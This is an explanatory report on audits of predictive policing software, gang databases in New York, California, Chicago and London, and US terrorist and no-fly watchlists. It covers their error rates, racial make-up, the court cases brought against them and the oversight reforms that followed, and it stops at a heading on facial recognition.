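Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the company's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. According to the American Mathematical Society's account, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This gap appeared even when the researchers assumed that extra patrols led to no extra arrests. When they assumed that extra patrols did lead to more arrests in the boxes,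 the new records fed back into the forecasts.

The company replied that the test did not match its product, which left out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, as Mic reported in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a good reply to the claim that Oakland shows how PredPol behaved in practice. But in making it, the company also conceded the main point, that the system's fairness depends on which crimes its makers choose to predict. Others objected that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a human rights research group, that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

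*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves mathematically why such loops occur. An urn of coloured balls can illustrate the argument. Suppose a town has one patrol and two districts, north and south. The urn starts with ten red balls for the north and ten blue balls for the south. Before each patrol, the police chief draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the patrol to the district that matches its colour. If the officers find a crime, the chief adds another ball of the same colour.

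Suppose officers find a crime on 60% of visits to the north and 30% of visits to the south. If patrols were proportional to crime, two-thirds of them would go north. But after about 2,000 patrols, a typical urn holds around 1,000 red balls for the north and 100 blue balls for the south, so ten out of every eleven patrols go north. The north gains balls faster because it gets more visits and each visit there is more likely to find a crime, so its share of patrols keeps rising towards 100%.

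Past bias can persist even if the districts are identical. Suppose officers find crime on 60% of visits to both, but the urn starts with 12 red balls and 8 blue ones because police used to prefer the north. On average, the share of red balls stays at 60% however long the process runs. The new data don't correct the imbalance, because officers find crime only where they go.

Ensign and Friedler show that the police can stop the loop without changing the software, by discounting finds in the district that gets more patrols. If 90% of patrols go north, the chief counts one in ten of the finds there and nine in ten of the finds in the south. Red balls, which represent finds in the north, are then added twice as fast as blue ones. This matches the real difference in crime, and the urn settles at two-thirds red. Including crimes that residents report also weakens the loop, because people can call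 the police from either district, but does not end it without a correction. The urn example leaves out deterrence. If patrols drove crime out of the north, officers would find less there and the imbalance would grow more slowly.

Evidence from real forecasts came in 2021, when journalists found more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one. Across 38 places, the software disproportionately sent officers to areas with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. The disparity doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because those areas may have had more crime or more people reporting it.

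Two years later, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) compared forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes that people later reported. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime, a hit rate below 0.5%. Any forecast for a small area and a few hours will usually miss, and some crimes go unreported, so the figure needs a comparison with other ways of choosing patrols. Even so, a forecast that is so rarely right is a weak reason to look harder at the people in the area it covers.

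### Compared with human judgement

In field trials in parts of Los Angeles and of Kent in England, researchers who included PredPol's developers compared its forecasts with those of police crime analysts. According to the Los Angeles inspector general's summary, crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those the analysts chose. Patrols in the software's places cut expected crime by 7.4%, about double the reduction when officers followed the analysts. A second paper on the Los Angeles trial found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in the proportion of arrests that involved people from minorities. Arrests were more common in the places the software chose, but higher crime there appeared to explain this.

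PredPol's founders used this result to argue that the software was no worse than human police analysts, as The Markup (2021) notes. This is a strong argument against simply going back to the old way of planning patrols, because analysts work from the same records and have their own habits. But the trial could not show that either method chose fairly. If the analysts and the software choose the same neighbourhoods because of those records, the arrests will look alike whether or not the choice was justified.

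The accuracy gains in the trials also started from a very low base. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies six future murderers per 100,000 people instead of one, a 500% improvement that would still leave police missing nearly all future murderers. They also cite another field experiment, in which block-level forecasts did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary hotspot policing.

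How much a forecast burdens residents depends on what officers do when they arrive. In January 2019, Los Angeles police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and 74% lasted less than a minute. The inspector general thought most were probably cars driving through or past. A patrol car passing for 30 seconds burdens people much less than 21 visits to a teenager's home, so person-based lists gave police more scope to harm the people they picked.

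### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

The best-known American programmes have ended, but predictive policing continues. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that at least 33 police forces had used some form of crime prediction, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for an AI crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to help police predict where knife crime and other offences will happen. The campaign group Statewatch published documents in April 2025 about a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people might kill. The ministry said the work was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction, but Statewatch argued that the data also covered people without any. European Union law has prohibited some predictions about individuals since February 2025.

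Researchers have counted 234 algorithms in public services in Latin America, but there is little public information about whether they are still in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the child protection system they audited is still scoring children, but they do not know whether the government adopted any of their recommendations.

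## What have reviews of gang databases found?

Los Angeles police gave people five points for belonging to a gang, and one version of Chicago's risk scores also counted gang membership. Police themselves decide who is a member, and many forces record their decisions in a *gang database*, a searchable list of suspected members. Software can easily find a name on such a list, so an accuracy audit would find few problems. Reviewers have instead looked for the evidence behind individual entries.

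### How a name gets on the list

The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023) describes the rules the city's police department (NYPD) used at the time. Officers could add someone in two ways. Under the first, it was enough that the person admitted membership, either to an officer or in a post on their own social media account, or that two independent sources named them as a member and police reasonably believed it.

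On the second route, officers needed any two of six grounds: the person was often at a known gang location, had gang documents, associated with known members, posted online with members while holding gang items, had a gang's tattoos or scars, or often wore the gang's colours and used its hand signs.

None of these grounds requires an arrest, and the NYPD did not tell people that it had listed them. In 2018 the chief of detectives told the city council that 90% of the nearly 17,000 people then on the list had at least one felony arrest, which leaves about 1,700 with none.

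A 16-year-old meets two of the six grounds if he lives in a public housing block that police have marked as a gang location and is Facebook friends with a classmate whom detectives believe to be a gang member. The inspectors found two minors whose "known gang location" was the public housing where they lived, and several people whose only recorded association was a Facebook friendship. An NYPD representative told them that writing "Happy Birthday" on a member's page could also count.

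Once the boy is on the list, any of the city's roughly 33,000 uniformed officers who searches for him sees the name of his supposed gang. About 10,000 of them can also open the forms that explain the entry.

### Checking entries against evidence

CalGang, a database that police forces across California share, listed roughly 150,000 people in 2016, according to Ho in *Auditor calls for DOJ oversight of Calif. gang database*. That year the California State Auditor, in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), asked four forces for their evidence for listing 100 of these people and found it inadequate for 13. Officers had recorded 563 separate grounds for listing the 100 people, and 131 of those grounds (23%) lacked support. The second percentage is higher because a person listed on several grounds could lose one and still belong in the database.

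In one case, the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office had listed a man on the grounds that he admitted gang membership when he was booked into jail and that his arrest was "consistent with gang activity". The jail's file showed that he had denied being a member, and the arrest was for resisting arrest.

The auditors also searched the whole database by computer. They found 42 people whose records showed them as under one year old when officers listed them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". These are almost certainly mistyped birth dates that nobody had noticed. Forces were supposed to delete a record after five years unless they added new grounds, but more than 600 people had later deletion dates, including more than 250 whose dates were over a century away.

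If 13% of all CalGang entries lacked support, about 20,000 people would be on the list without adequate grounds. But four forces cannot represent the whole state, and a thin file does not prove that a person has no gang ties, since an officer may have failed to write down what he knew. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2016) reported that the Sonoma sheriff's office disputed the findings and defended "a model criminal intelligence system". However, the committee that ran CalGang could not offer a better estimate, because its own audits covered less than 1% of records and administrators reported the results only orally.

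In New York, the inspectors compared 494 entries from 2018 to 2022 with the forms officers had filled in to justify them. Some forms contained little more than a request to add a named person to a named gang. The quality of the evidence depended on which ground for inclusion officers had used.

| Ground for listing | What the inspectors found in the files |
|---|---|
| Admission to an officer | Officers generally recorded names, dates and what the person said |
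| Admission on social media | Descriptions were often vague, and in some files emojis alone counted as an admission |
| Two independent sources | Of 136 entries, 27 named only one source and 10 named none |
| Known gang location | Some files gave a whole police precinct, an entire housing project or the person's own home |
| Known associates | Fewer than a third gave enough detail |
| Tattoos or scars | Most did not describe the mark |
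| Colours and hand signs | Officers seldom used these grounds but generally documented them well |

Names also stayed on the list too long. The NYPD's policy was to review adults every three years and minors every two. Police had reviewed 211 of the 494 entries, only 18 of them on time. Another 179 were overdue and still unreviewed. One detective handled the reviews and typically faced 400 to 450 entries a day. In at least three cases, police kept a minor on the list because the entry was less than three years old.

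### What New York fixed

The NYPD accepted 11 of the inspectors' 17 recommendations. In October 2023 it abolished the second route, so associates, tattoos and locations no longer count by themselves, and it told officers to attach screenshots of any post they relied on. The inspectors then examined the records of 531 people for a follow-up report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2025). They judged four of the eight reforms they checked complete and the other four partly complete.

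The paperwork had improved. Police added 148 people under the new rules, 97 of them because of social media posts alone, and those 97 files contained images or links that a reviewer could follow up. The 31 entries that relied on two sources were weaker. In 19 of them, the explanations lacked detail and looked copied and pasted, and one file had the wrong person's name. In four, the officer who proposed the entry had counted himself as one of the two independent sources.

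The new rules also required police to tell parents within 60 days that they had listed a child, unless this would endanger an investigation. Police had added 80 minors and notified none of their parents, though they gave that reason for only 53 of them. The inspectors recorded this reform as "partially implemented" because the policy existed.

In September 2025, after the inspectors asked for missing forms, the NYPD discovered 3,846 entries that its system had never put forward for review. Under the new rules, a person stays on the list only after an arrest for a violent, weapons or gang-related crime, or while on parole, on probation or in custody. Staff checked the entries and removed 3,478 of them, or 90%, because the people met none of those conditions. Until their entries were removed, any officer who looked them up would have seen a gang label.

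This shows that the entries were out of date, not that they were groundless from the start. The rate may also be unusual, since police renewed the entries of 23 of 33 people in another overdue batch. But in 2023 the inspectors had recommended reviewing every entry within a year, and the NYPD had rejected the idea. Such a review would probably have caught most of these entries two years earlier.

The NYPD's criminal group database shrank from 16,141 people in December 2022 to 8,563 in October 2025. Police had also been adding people more slowly. Michael Gerber, the department's deputy commissioner for legal matters, testified that police had added 682 people since 2023 and removed 3,192, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent changes and improvements to the criminal group database policies* (2025).

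### Chicago and London

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found that the city had no single gang database. Inspectors interviewed staff, watched training and analysed arrest data. They found gang labels spread over at least 18 forms and record systems, so deleting one label may leave others untouched. Officers had labelled 134,242 people as gang members during arrests. The police had no way to tell people about the label, hear an appeal, clear out old labels or correct wrong ones.

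The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021) found that the police had made minimal progress on the new, unified system they had promised two years earlier. A newer draft of the system's rules would have let district officers add people without arresting them, but for eight months the public could see only an older draft without that change. Police staff told the inspectors that gang information often becomes inaccurate as soon as it is recorded. An oversight board shut the database down in 2023, according to the New York Amsterdam News.

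London's police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or becoming its victims. The Information Commissioner's Office investigated after a complaint from Amnesty International. It found that the database had a valid purpose but that police used it inconsistently, Local Government Lawyer reported. According to OnLondon's *Met police slammed for multiple and serious failures in use of gangs*, the rules were unclear and nobody had exercised effective central control for several years.

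In November 2018 the regulator gave the Met six months to make changes. Verdict reported that the force had to erase the records of people who did not meet the criteria and distinguish properly between victims and suspects. Chicago's list of likely victims had also blurred that distinction. The Met removed 374 people but said the matrix had "saved lives", according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The Met stopped using the matrix in 2024.

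### What the racial make-up of the lists can show

Black and Hispanic people made up 99% of New York's list in December 2022, 95% of the people whom Chicago's officers labelled, and 85% of those in CalGang. Young Black men and boys made up more than three-quarters of London's matrix, according to Amnesty, as reported by The Independent. These groups therefore carry most of the burden of the lists, including their unsupported and outdated entries.

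These findings do not show why most people in New York's database are Black or Hispanic. The NYPD says its database targets violent street gangs, and that most suspects and victims of violent street crime in the city are Black or Hispanic. Critics say bias enters through the criteria, the neighbourhoods police watch or the judgement of individual officers. Either explanation could produce such a list, and telling them apart requires an independent measure of who belongs to violent gangs.

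After police tightened the rules and removed thousands of people, the racial make-up of the list stayed much the same. This also does not settle whether the loose criteria caused that make-up, because if 99% of a list is Black or Hispanic, removing half of it will leave the share between 98% and 100%, whichever names police remove.

Chicago's inspectors made a more useful comparison by looking only at people already labelled. Black and Latino people received more gang arrest cards per person than white people, and received them at both younger and older ages. However, officers filled in the cards when they arrested someone, so people arrested more often would collect more cards even if officers applied the label evenly.

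The definition of a gang also affects who is listed. NYPD officials told the city council in 2025 that they did not enter Italian American mobsters because the database was for street gangs. A mafia member could meet every criterion and still be left out. This exclusion applies before officers assess anyone, and checking the files would not reveal it because the people left out have no files.

### Where the label goes

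California's auditors found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang in support of expert opinions on whether someone was a gang member. Three law enforcement agencies also admitted using it for employment or military screening. CalGang's rules banned agencies from using it as the basis for expert opinion or for job checks. Officials told the auditors that being in the database hardly affected anyone, because it only pointed officers to other records.

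New York's prosecutors told the inspectors that an entry in the database is not admissible evidence and does not decide charges or plea offers, and some doubted that the information was current. NYPD policy forbids sharing database information with immigration authorities, the public housing authority or private employers, and the force said that no outside agency had asked for it. The ban does not cover gang information that police keep elsewhere. Disputes over the accuracy of gang databases have arisen in immigration cases in other parts of the country, including *Ortiz v Garland*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2022.

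### Did the list harm anyone?

The New York inspectors reported in 2023 that they had found no evidence that the database had harmed anyone. They suggested that the database might be harmless, or that officers might get the same label from precinct records, making any harm impossible to trace to the database. They also noted that people who do not know police have listed them cannot attribute harm to the list. The Legal Aid Society had filed about 550 requests to find out whether its clients were on it, and the NYPD had refused about 98% of them.

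The inspectors wrote that finding out whether listing does harm would require following people on the list over time and tracking their jobs, housing and education, which was "beyond the scope" of their work. Advocates had told them about people who believed the database had hurt them, three of whom were on it. One had spent more than 18 months in jail and pleaded guilty to a marijuana charge after many of the more serious charges were dismissed. The inspectors did not determine whether the listing played any part. Both their finding, which suggests the list is safe, and the three cases, which suggest it is dangerous, are therefore weak evidence.

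A better study would compare people on the list with similar people who are not on it. RAND's researchers built such a comparison for Chicago's list of likely victims. In New York, the software faults may have created one by chance. A vendor's coding error disrupted the review dates of 1,959 people, and the 3,846 forgotten entries never came up for review. Researchers could take everyone who no longer qualified on the day their review was due and compare those whom police removed promptly with those who stayed on the list because of a fault.

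If the faults occurred more or less at random, the people who kept the label and those who lost it should be much alike. If police stopped 30% of the first group and 20% of the second over the next year, the label would be the likely cause of the difference. The researchers would need records of stops, charges and bail, plus a log of each time an officer saw the label. They would probably underestimate the label's effect, because local officers may keep treating someone as a gang member after his entry is removed.

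The same comparison could also show whether the database has benefits, since the case for them lacks data too. The NYPD says the database keeps knowledge that would otherwise be lost when officers retire or transfer. If someone shoots a member of one gang, officers who know of its rivalry with another can send patrols to prevent revenge. An NYPD spokesperson told the New York Amsterdam News in October 2025 that the database had helped police take hundreds of guns off the streets, and credited such tools with that year's record low in shootings.

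The example about revenge is plausible, but police officials could not give the city council data on how much crime the database had prevented. Shootings reached their low while the list was shrinking by thousands, so the drop is not evidence that the city needed the names that were removed. Even the NYPD's Operation Ceasefire, which tries to reach people at risk of gun violence, chooses them using local officers' knowledge rather than the database.

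### Lawsuits and the campaign for abolition

In April 2025 three Black men sued New York City anonymously, alleging that the database discriminates by race. All three deny ever belonging to a gang. Police listed one of them, an emergency medical technician for the fire department, in 2015 after two sources named him as a gang member. According to the lawsuit, this led police to accuse him falsely of attempted murder, and he spent two years in jail before his acquittal. He now limits visits to relatives in the housing development where he grew up to avoid the police. If the court accepts his account, it would be the kind of evidence of harm that the inspectors did not find.

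Earlier challenges to gang databases had limited success. As of April 2023, no American court had found one unlawful, although a lawsuit in Providence, Rhode Island, led to a 2020 consent order that reformed the city's database. In New York, a man who said his listing had cost him work lost his case in 2021. The file the city produced in court listed him as having "self-admitted" gang membership, based only on his social media posts.

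Campaigners want the city to abolish the database, and a city council bill, Int. 798, would do so and stop the city from creating another. Obi Afriyie, an organiser at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, opposes notifying parents, one of the main reforms the inspectors proposed. He argues that a letter calling a 13-year-old a gang member could destroy trust in the police. The inspectors proposed both notices and a way to appeal, but the NYPD accepted only the notices.

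Campaigners also object that the inspectors cannot enforce their recommendations. The New York City Department of Investigation reported in 2026 that the police and the civilian complaints board had implemented, partly implemented or accepted in principle more than 75% of the 277 recommendations it had made over 11 years, a figure that combines finished reforms with promises. In a letter of 15 January 2026, the NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 recommendations from the follow-up review, including notifying parents and having a supervisor check renewals, both of which it had already accepted in 2023. Five months later, in *Under the Gun Part 2*, Chaffers (2026) still reported alarm in the neighbourhoods where police combine the database with street stops.

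## What have reviews of no-fly lists and terrorist watchlists found?

New York's inspectors could read the forms behind the police gang database and publicly report what was missing. Outsiders can learn much less about the US terrorist watchlist, which covers far more people and rests on classified files. Officials usually refuse to confirm or deny that a particular person is on it. Auditors, judges and Senate staff have still examined parts of the system. They found people mistaken for someone on the list, and listings that were groundless or long outdated. A traveller at an airport can't tell which kind of error has affected them.

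### How a name reaches the list

Until 2003 the federal government relied on at least a dozen separate terrorist watchlists, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007). A presidential directive ordered agencies to merge them, and a new Terrorist Screening Center, administered by the FBI, managed the combined list.

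An agency that suspects someone of terrorism nominates that person for the watchlist. The FBI vets nominations in purely domestic cases. The National Counterterrorism Center vets the international ones and keeps its own database of suspects, which held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. Analysts at the screening center check each record again before adding it to the watchlist, and copies go to the systems that border officers, visa officials and police search. When a state trooper looks up a driver stopped for speeding, the search covers the watchlist. If a name seems to match, the trooper gets a message to phone the screening center, where staff look for further details and say whether the driver is the person on the list.

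Some people on the terrorist watchlist are also on the No Fly List and cannot board a flight to, from or within the United States. Others are on a "selectee" list and can fly after extra screening.

To add someone to the main watchlist, officials need "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific information which, together with sensible inferences from it, suggests that the person is or has been knowingly involved in terrorism. They don't need proof or a criminal charge. The No Fly List also requires a judgement that the person poses a threat of committing a violent terrorist act. Exceptions let officials list some people who do not meet the main standard. The Washington Times (2023) reports that these "exception records" include relatives of terrorists, people the military has detained and people associated with international crime.

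Few watchlist entries are meant to lead to an arrest. Each record in the FBI's police system has a code for how to handle the person, based on whether there is an arrest warrant, a reason to detain them, or only an interest in learning more about them. In March 2007, 96.8% of the records had the code for only an interest in learning more.

Travellers who think the list has caused them trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which calls the process "redress". The department passes complaints that seem to involve the watchlist to the screening center, where staff review the record, consult the agency that nominated the person, and correct or delete the entry if necessary.

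### Name confusion and Secure Flight

For years the airlines themselves checked passengers against the government's lists, often using little more than a name. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because a name like his was on a list.

Calls to the screening center give some idea of how common such confusion was. The center recorded more than 99,000 calls between December 2003 and May 2007, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Staff decided that the person was the one on the list in 53.4% of the calls and somebody else in 43.4%, and they couldn't settle the rest. That makes about 43,000 mistaken matches, a tiny number beside the roughly 270 million people whom officials screened each month, but it probably leaves out many travellers whom staff delayed and then cleared without calling the center.

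The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over watchlist matching from the airlines in 2009 and 2010 under its Secure Flight programme. Passengers now give their full name, date of birth and sex when they book. Suppose the No Fly List includes an Ali Hassan born on 3 May 1975, and ten men called Ali Hassan book flights in the same week. An airline clerk who has only the name might stop all ten, but the birth dates clear everyone except the man on the list. Passengers still mistaken for a suspect can apply for a redress number and enter it when booking.

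Secure Flight can only work with the details in the record, though. In 2007 a watchlist record needed only part of a name and one other piece of information, such as a date of birth. When auditors tested 105 records that year, 35 had details that didn't match other agencies' databases.

Secure Flight also does not help the one Ali Hassan it correctly identifies. If he is on the list because of an investigation the FBI closed three years ago, Secure Flight will stop him every time he tries to fly, more reliably than the airlines did.

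### Too many names and too few

The 2007 audit mostly tested data quality. The center had already put the 105 records through its routine checks, yet 38% still contained errors or inconsistencies. Five records gave officers the wrong instructions for handling the person, and seven had not reached every screening system that needed them. Counting other lapses, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that frontline officers could not see. The 38% covers only faulty data, and the auditors did not estimate how many of the people were innocent.

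The center's own staff produced better evidence about who belonged on the list. In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the criteria for the No Fly List, and staff reviewed all 71,872 records on it. They concluded in January 2007 that the list should shrink to 34,230 records. They recommended moving 22,412 records to the selectee list and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. Applying the criteria carefully, with no change to the matching, therefore cut the list by more than half.

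Staff also found 2,682 watchlist records that were not reaching any screening system, and decided that 2,118 of them should not have been on the list. Those entries are unlikely to have harmed anyone, because no border or roadside officer could see them. An audit may exaggerate the harm if it counts bad entries but never checks who can see them.

Complaints also exposed errors. The center closed 388 redress complaints between January 2005 and February 2007, and 45% of the watchlist records involved needed correcting or deleting. This is not an error rate for the whole list, because people who complain are more likely to have a problem and some corrections only added information. The auditors were still concerned enough to suggest that the center review the records that most often produced matches, without waiting for complaints.

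*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, compared the watchlist with case files at the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis. Under FBI policy, agents were supposed to nominate everyone under investigation for international terrorism, even in a preliminary inquiry, and usually to remove them when the case closed.

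| What the auditors checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FBI nominate its suspects? | 216 investigations | In 32 (15%), at least one suspect was missing |
| Did it nominate them on time? | 95 newly opened investigations | 74 (78%) were late and took 42 days on average |
| Did agents add new details, such as a passport number? | 12 investigations that had turned up new details | In 8 (67%), they did not |
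| Did the FBI remove people when it closed the case? | 85 closed investigations | 61 (72%) were late and took 60 days on average, and 7 (8%) left the person on the list against policy |
| Did people listed under old or unrelated case labels still belong there? | 101 people | The FBI removed 59 (58%) after the auditors asked about them |

The last row came from a search of all 68,669 identities that the FBI had put forward through its ordinary channels. About 35% had case labels that were out of date or had nothing to do with terrorism. Not all of these listings were wrong, because the FBI was still investigating some of the people or could justify keeping them. The 59 people it removed had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two of them were dead, and officials had encountered ten of the others a total of 49 times while those ten were needlessly listed.

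People missing from the list could be dangerous. In at least three investigations, someone with the same name as an unlisted suspect entered the United States. Nine more people whose names matched those of suspects tried to cross the border while the FBI was late in listing the suspects.

The people whom the FBI was slow to remove suffered less dramatic harm. Officials encountered nine of them a total of 13 times and delayed travel in at least six of those encounters. At least once, officials mistook another traveller for someone who should already have been removed from the list. An accuracy audit would record that as a false match, although removing the old entry on time would have prevented it.

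Suspects were missing from watchlists, and leftover names stayed on them, for much the same reasons. Agents forgot the forms, misunderstood the rules or waited for headquarters to act. Better paperwork would help both security officials and innocent travellers by adding the missing suspects and removing the leftover names.

The auditors were also concerned about entries that did not come from FBI investigations. One official estimated that FBI staff had forwarded about 50,000 names of people in US military detention, beginning with prisoners in Afghanistan. The staff relied on the Defense Department's judgement, and many names came with little or no explanation of the link to terrorism. The FBI had no active process for removing them.

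Three field offices cannot represent the whole FBI, and these findings are more than 15 years old. Courthouse News reports that a later audit found much improvement in some areas, though the FBI still took about 78 days to remove people who were not under investigation after deciding that they no longer posed a threat. The audits were also narrower than a full target audit because they checked whether agents followed FBI policy. An entry passed if an agent opened a preliminary investigation because of a weak tip and nominated the suspect promptly, so the audits probably missed people whose investigations should never have begun.

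Seven months after the 2009 audit, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to detonate properly. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria, and his name was in the National Counterterrorism Center's database, but nobody had added him to the watchlist. Officials then loosened the rules so that information from a single credible source could justify a listing.

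That was an understandable response, and it shows that officials are under more pressure to add names than to leave them out. An official will face a public inquiry for leaving out a bomber but may never hear about listing a harmless student. The watchlist grew from 150,000 records to at least 1.8 million in two decades, according to The Washington Times.

### What the courts decided

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, and held her for about two hours. Two months earlier, an FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List because he misread a form that asked him to tick the lists she should *not* go on. He learned of the mistake only eight years later, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

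The match was correct, and the government conceded that Ibrahim was no threat. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), Judge William Alsup ruled that the government had denied her due process. He ordered it to correct every record affected by the mistake and to tell her that she was not on the No Fly List. The case also revealed that officials had kept her on the wider watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard.

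Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents who could not board flights brought *Latif v. Holder*. In 2014, Judge Anna Brown ruled that the redress process was unconstitutional because the government did not tell them whether or why they were on the No Fly List, which left them no real way to respond. She did not decide whether any of them belonged on the list. The government later told seven of the 13 that they were not on it.

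US citizens and permanent residents whom airlines turn away because of the no-fly list can now learn that they are on it, and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019, in *Kashem v. Barr*. The change helps only a small minority of the people on the wider watchlist, because about 6,000 of more than a million are American, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, which describes a 2025 report by the federal privacy board.

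Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, was in Sudan in 2010 when he learned he was on the No Fly List. He said FBI agents offered to help him get off it if he became an informant at his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and that he refused. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that the case was over.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government had not ended Fikre's lawsuit by removing him from the no-fly list. The government had promised not to list him again "based on the currently available information", but the court said this did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in the future. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. The ruling matters for audits because an agency can no longer count on ending a lawsuit, and the examination of its reasons, by removing a name.

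Challenges to the wider watchlist have had less success. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a group of US citizens that delays and searches at borders and airports violated their right to due process.

### Secrecy and what outsiders can learn

Officials argue that confirming who is on the list would endanger investigations, intelligence work and the people who do it. Suppose the FBI is watching five members of a terrorist cell and lists all five. If one of them could find out that he is listed by filling in a complaint form, he could warn the others, change his passport or stop using his phone. A sixth member whom the government had missed could use the same form to learn that he is free to travel.

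This is a good reason not to answer every question about the list, though it is weaker when airline staff have just refused to let the person board. The government's own instructions suggest that not every listing needs the same protection. In 2007, about 5% of the records for border officers carried an instruction not to meet the traveller at the plane or reveal a possible listing. A government can also let auditors with security clearance read the reasons for a listing without publishing them, as it did for the inspector general.

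Secrecy makes it hard to trace the harm watchlists cause. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a 2023 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, describes people who were embarrassed, lost job opportunities or even faced wrongful arrest. The staff warned that overlapping layers of screening may burden US citizens. They counted 22 reasons officials might stop and screen a traveller, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate report claims US terrorist watchlists could violate a traveler's rights*. Someone whom officers search on every trip may therefore be on the watchlist, share a name with someone who is, or have come to their attention for some other reason.

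The staff did not check a sample of entries against the evidence, so their report can't show how many listings are groundless. The committee's chairman, Peters, asked inspectors general to do a joint assessment, led by the Justice Department's inspector general. He said Arab and Muslim American constituents had long complained of undue screening.

The size of the list is uncertain. *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (Axios, 2023) cites a CBS investigation for its figure, whereas the privacy board counted more than one million people. Part of the difference may come from counting records rather than people. In 2008 the watchlist held 1.1 million identities but only about 400,000 people, because each alias can have its own record. National security officials told CBS that some people should probably come off the list, but that the center had too few staff to audit every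 file regularly.

In January 2023, a Swiss hacker found a 2019 copy of the No Fly List on an unsecured airline server. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, analysed about 1.5 million entries and concluded that more than 98% referred to Muslims. Its analysts had to infer religion from names, and the file did not include the reasons for the listings.

Counting entries instead of people also inflates the share of people whose names have many spellings in English. If each Muslim on the list appeared under ten spellings and everyone else under one, 98% of entries would correspond to about 83% of people. That is still a very high share, and the real ratio is probably lower than ten to one, which would make the share higher. But, as with New York's gang database, we can't tell from the share alone whether it resulted from bias or from the choice to pursue al-Qaeda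 and Islamic State.

### Quiet Skies and the list since 2025

Under a programme called Quiet Skies, the TSA watched some travellers who were not on the watchlist. It applied rules to travel data to pick out people for extra screening, and sent air marshals to observe some of them in airports and on planes. The Boston Globe revealed in 2018 that marshals noted such things as whether a traveller slept on the flight or sweated heavily. The programme resembled predictive policing more than a watchlist, because the TSA used rules to select the targets. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the TSA had not set the goals and measures it needed to show that the programme worked.

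Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, saying it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attacks. The lack of any measure of success was a stronger reason to doubt the programme, because attacks on planes are so rare that even a useful programme might go years without stopping one. Noem also accused the previous administration of using the programme against political opponents. Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who became director of national intelligence in 2025, had said she was one of its targets.

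Noem's decision left the No Fly List and the watchlist in place. In February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs, including MS-13 and Tren de Aragua, as foreign terrorist organisations. People whom officials suspect of belonging to these groups can now qualify for the terrorist watchlist, so a broader definition of terrorism can lengthen the list without any change to the listing standard. Disputed gang labels in police databases could also now affect who is put on it.

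Complaints about the watchlist now come from both parties. In January 2026, a Senate committee led by Republican Rand Paul published documents about a Catholic school teacher in Texas. *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, reports that the FBI put her on a domestic terrorist watchlist and monitored her for nearly two years because of unverified information.

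Independent oversight has weakened over the same period. President Trump removed three of the privacy board's members within days of its watchlist report in January 2025. By April 2026 the board had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

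## Who is put on facial recognition watchlists?

The US government keeps its reasons for terrorist listings secret. British police don't name the people on their facial recognition watchlists, but they publish the rules for choosing them. London's Metropolitan Police also publishes where it deploys the system, how many people are on the watchlist and the results. Outsiders can therefore check some of the choices officers make, but rarely the evidence for listing a particular person.

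### Three ways to search for a face

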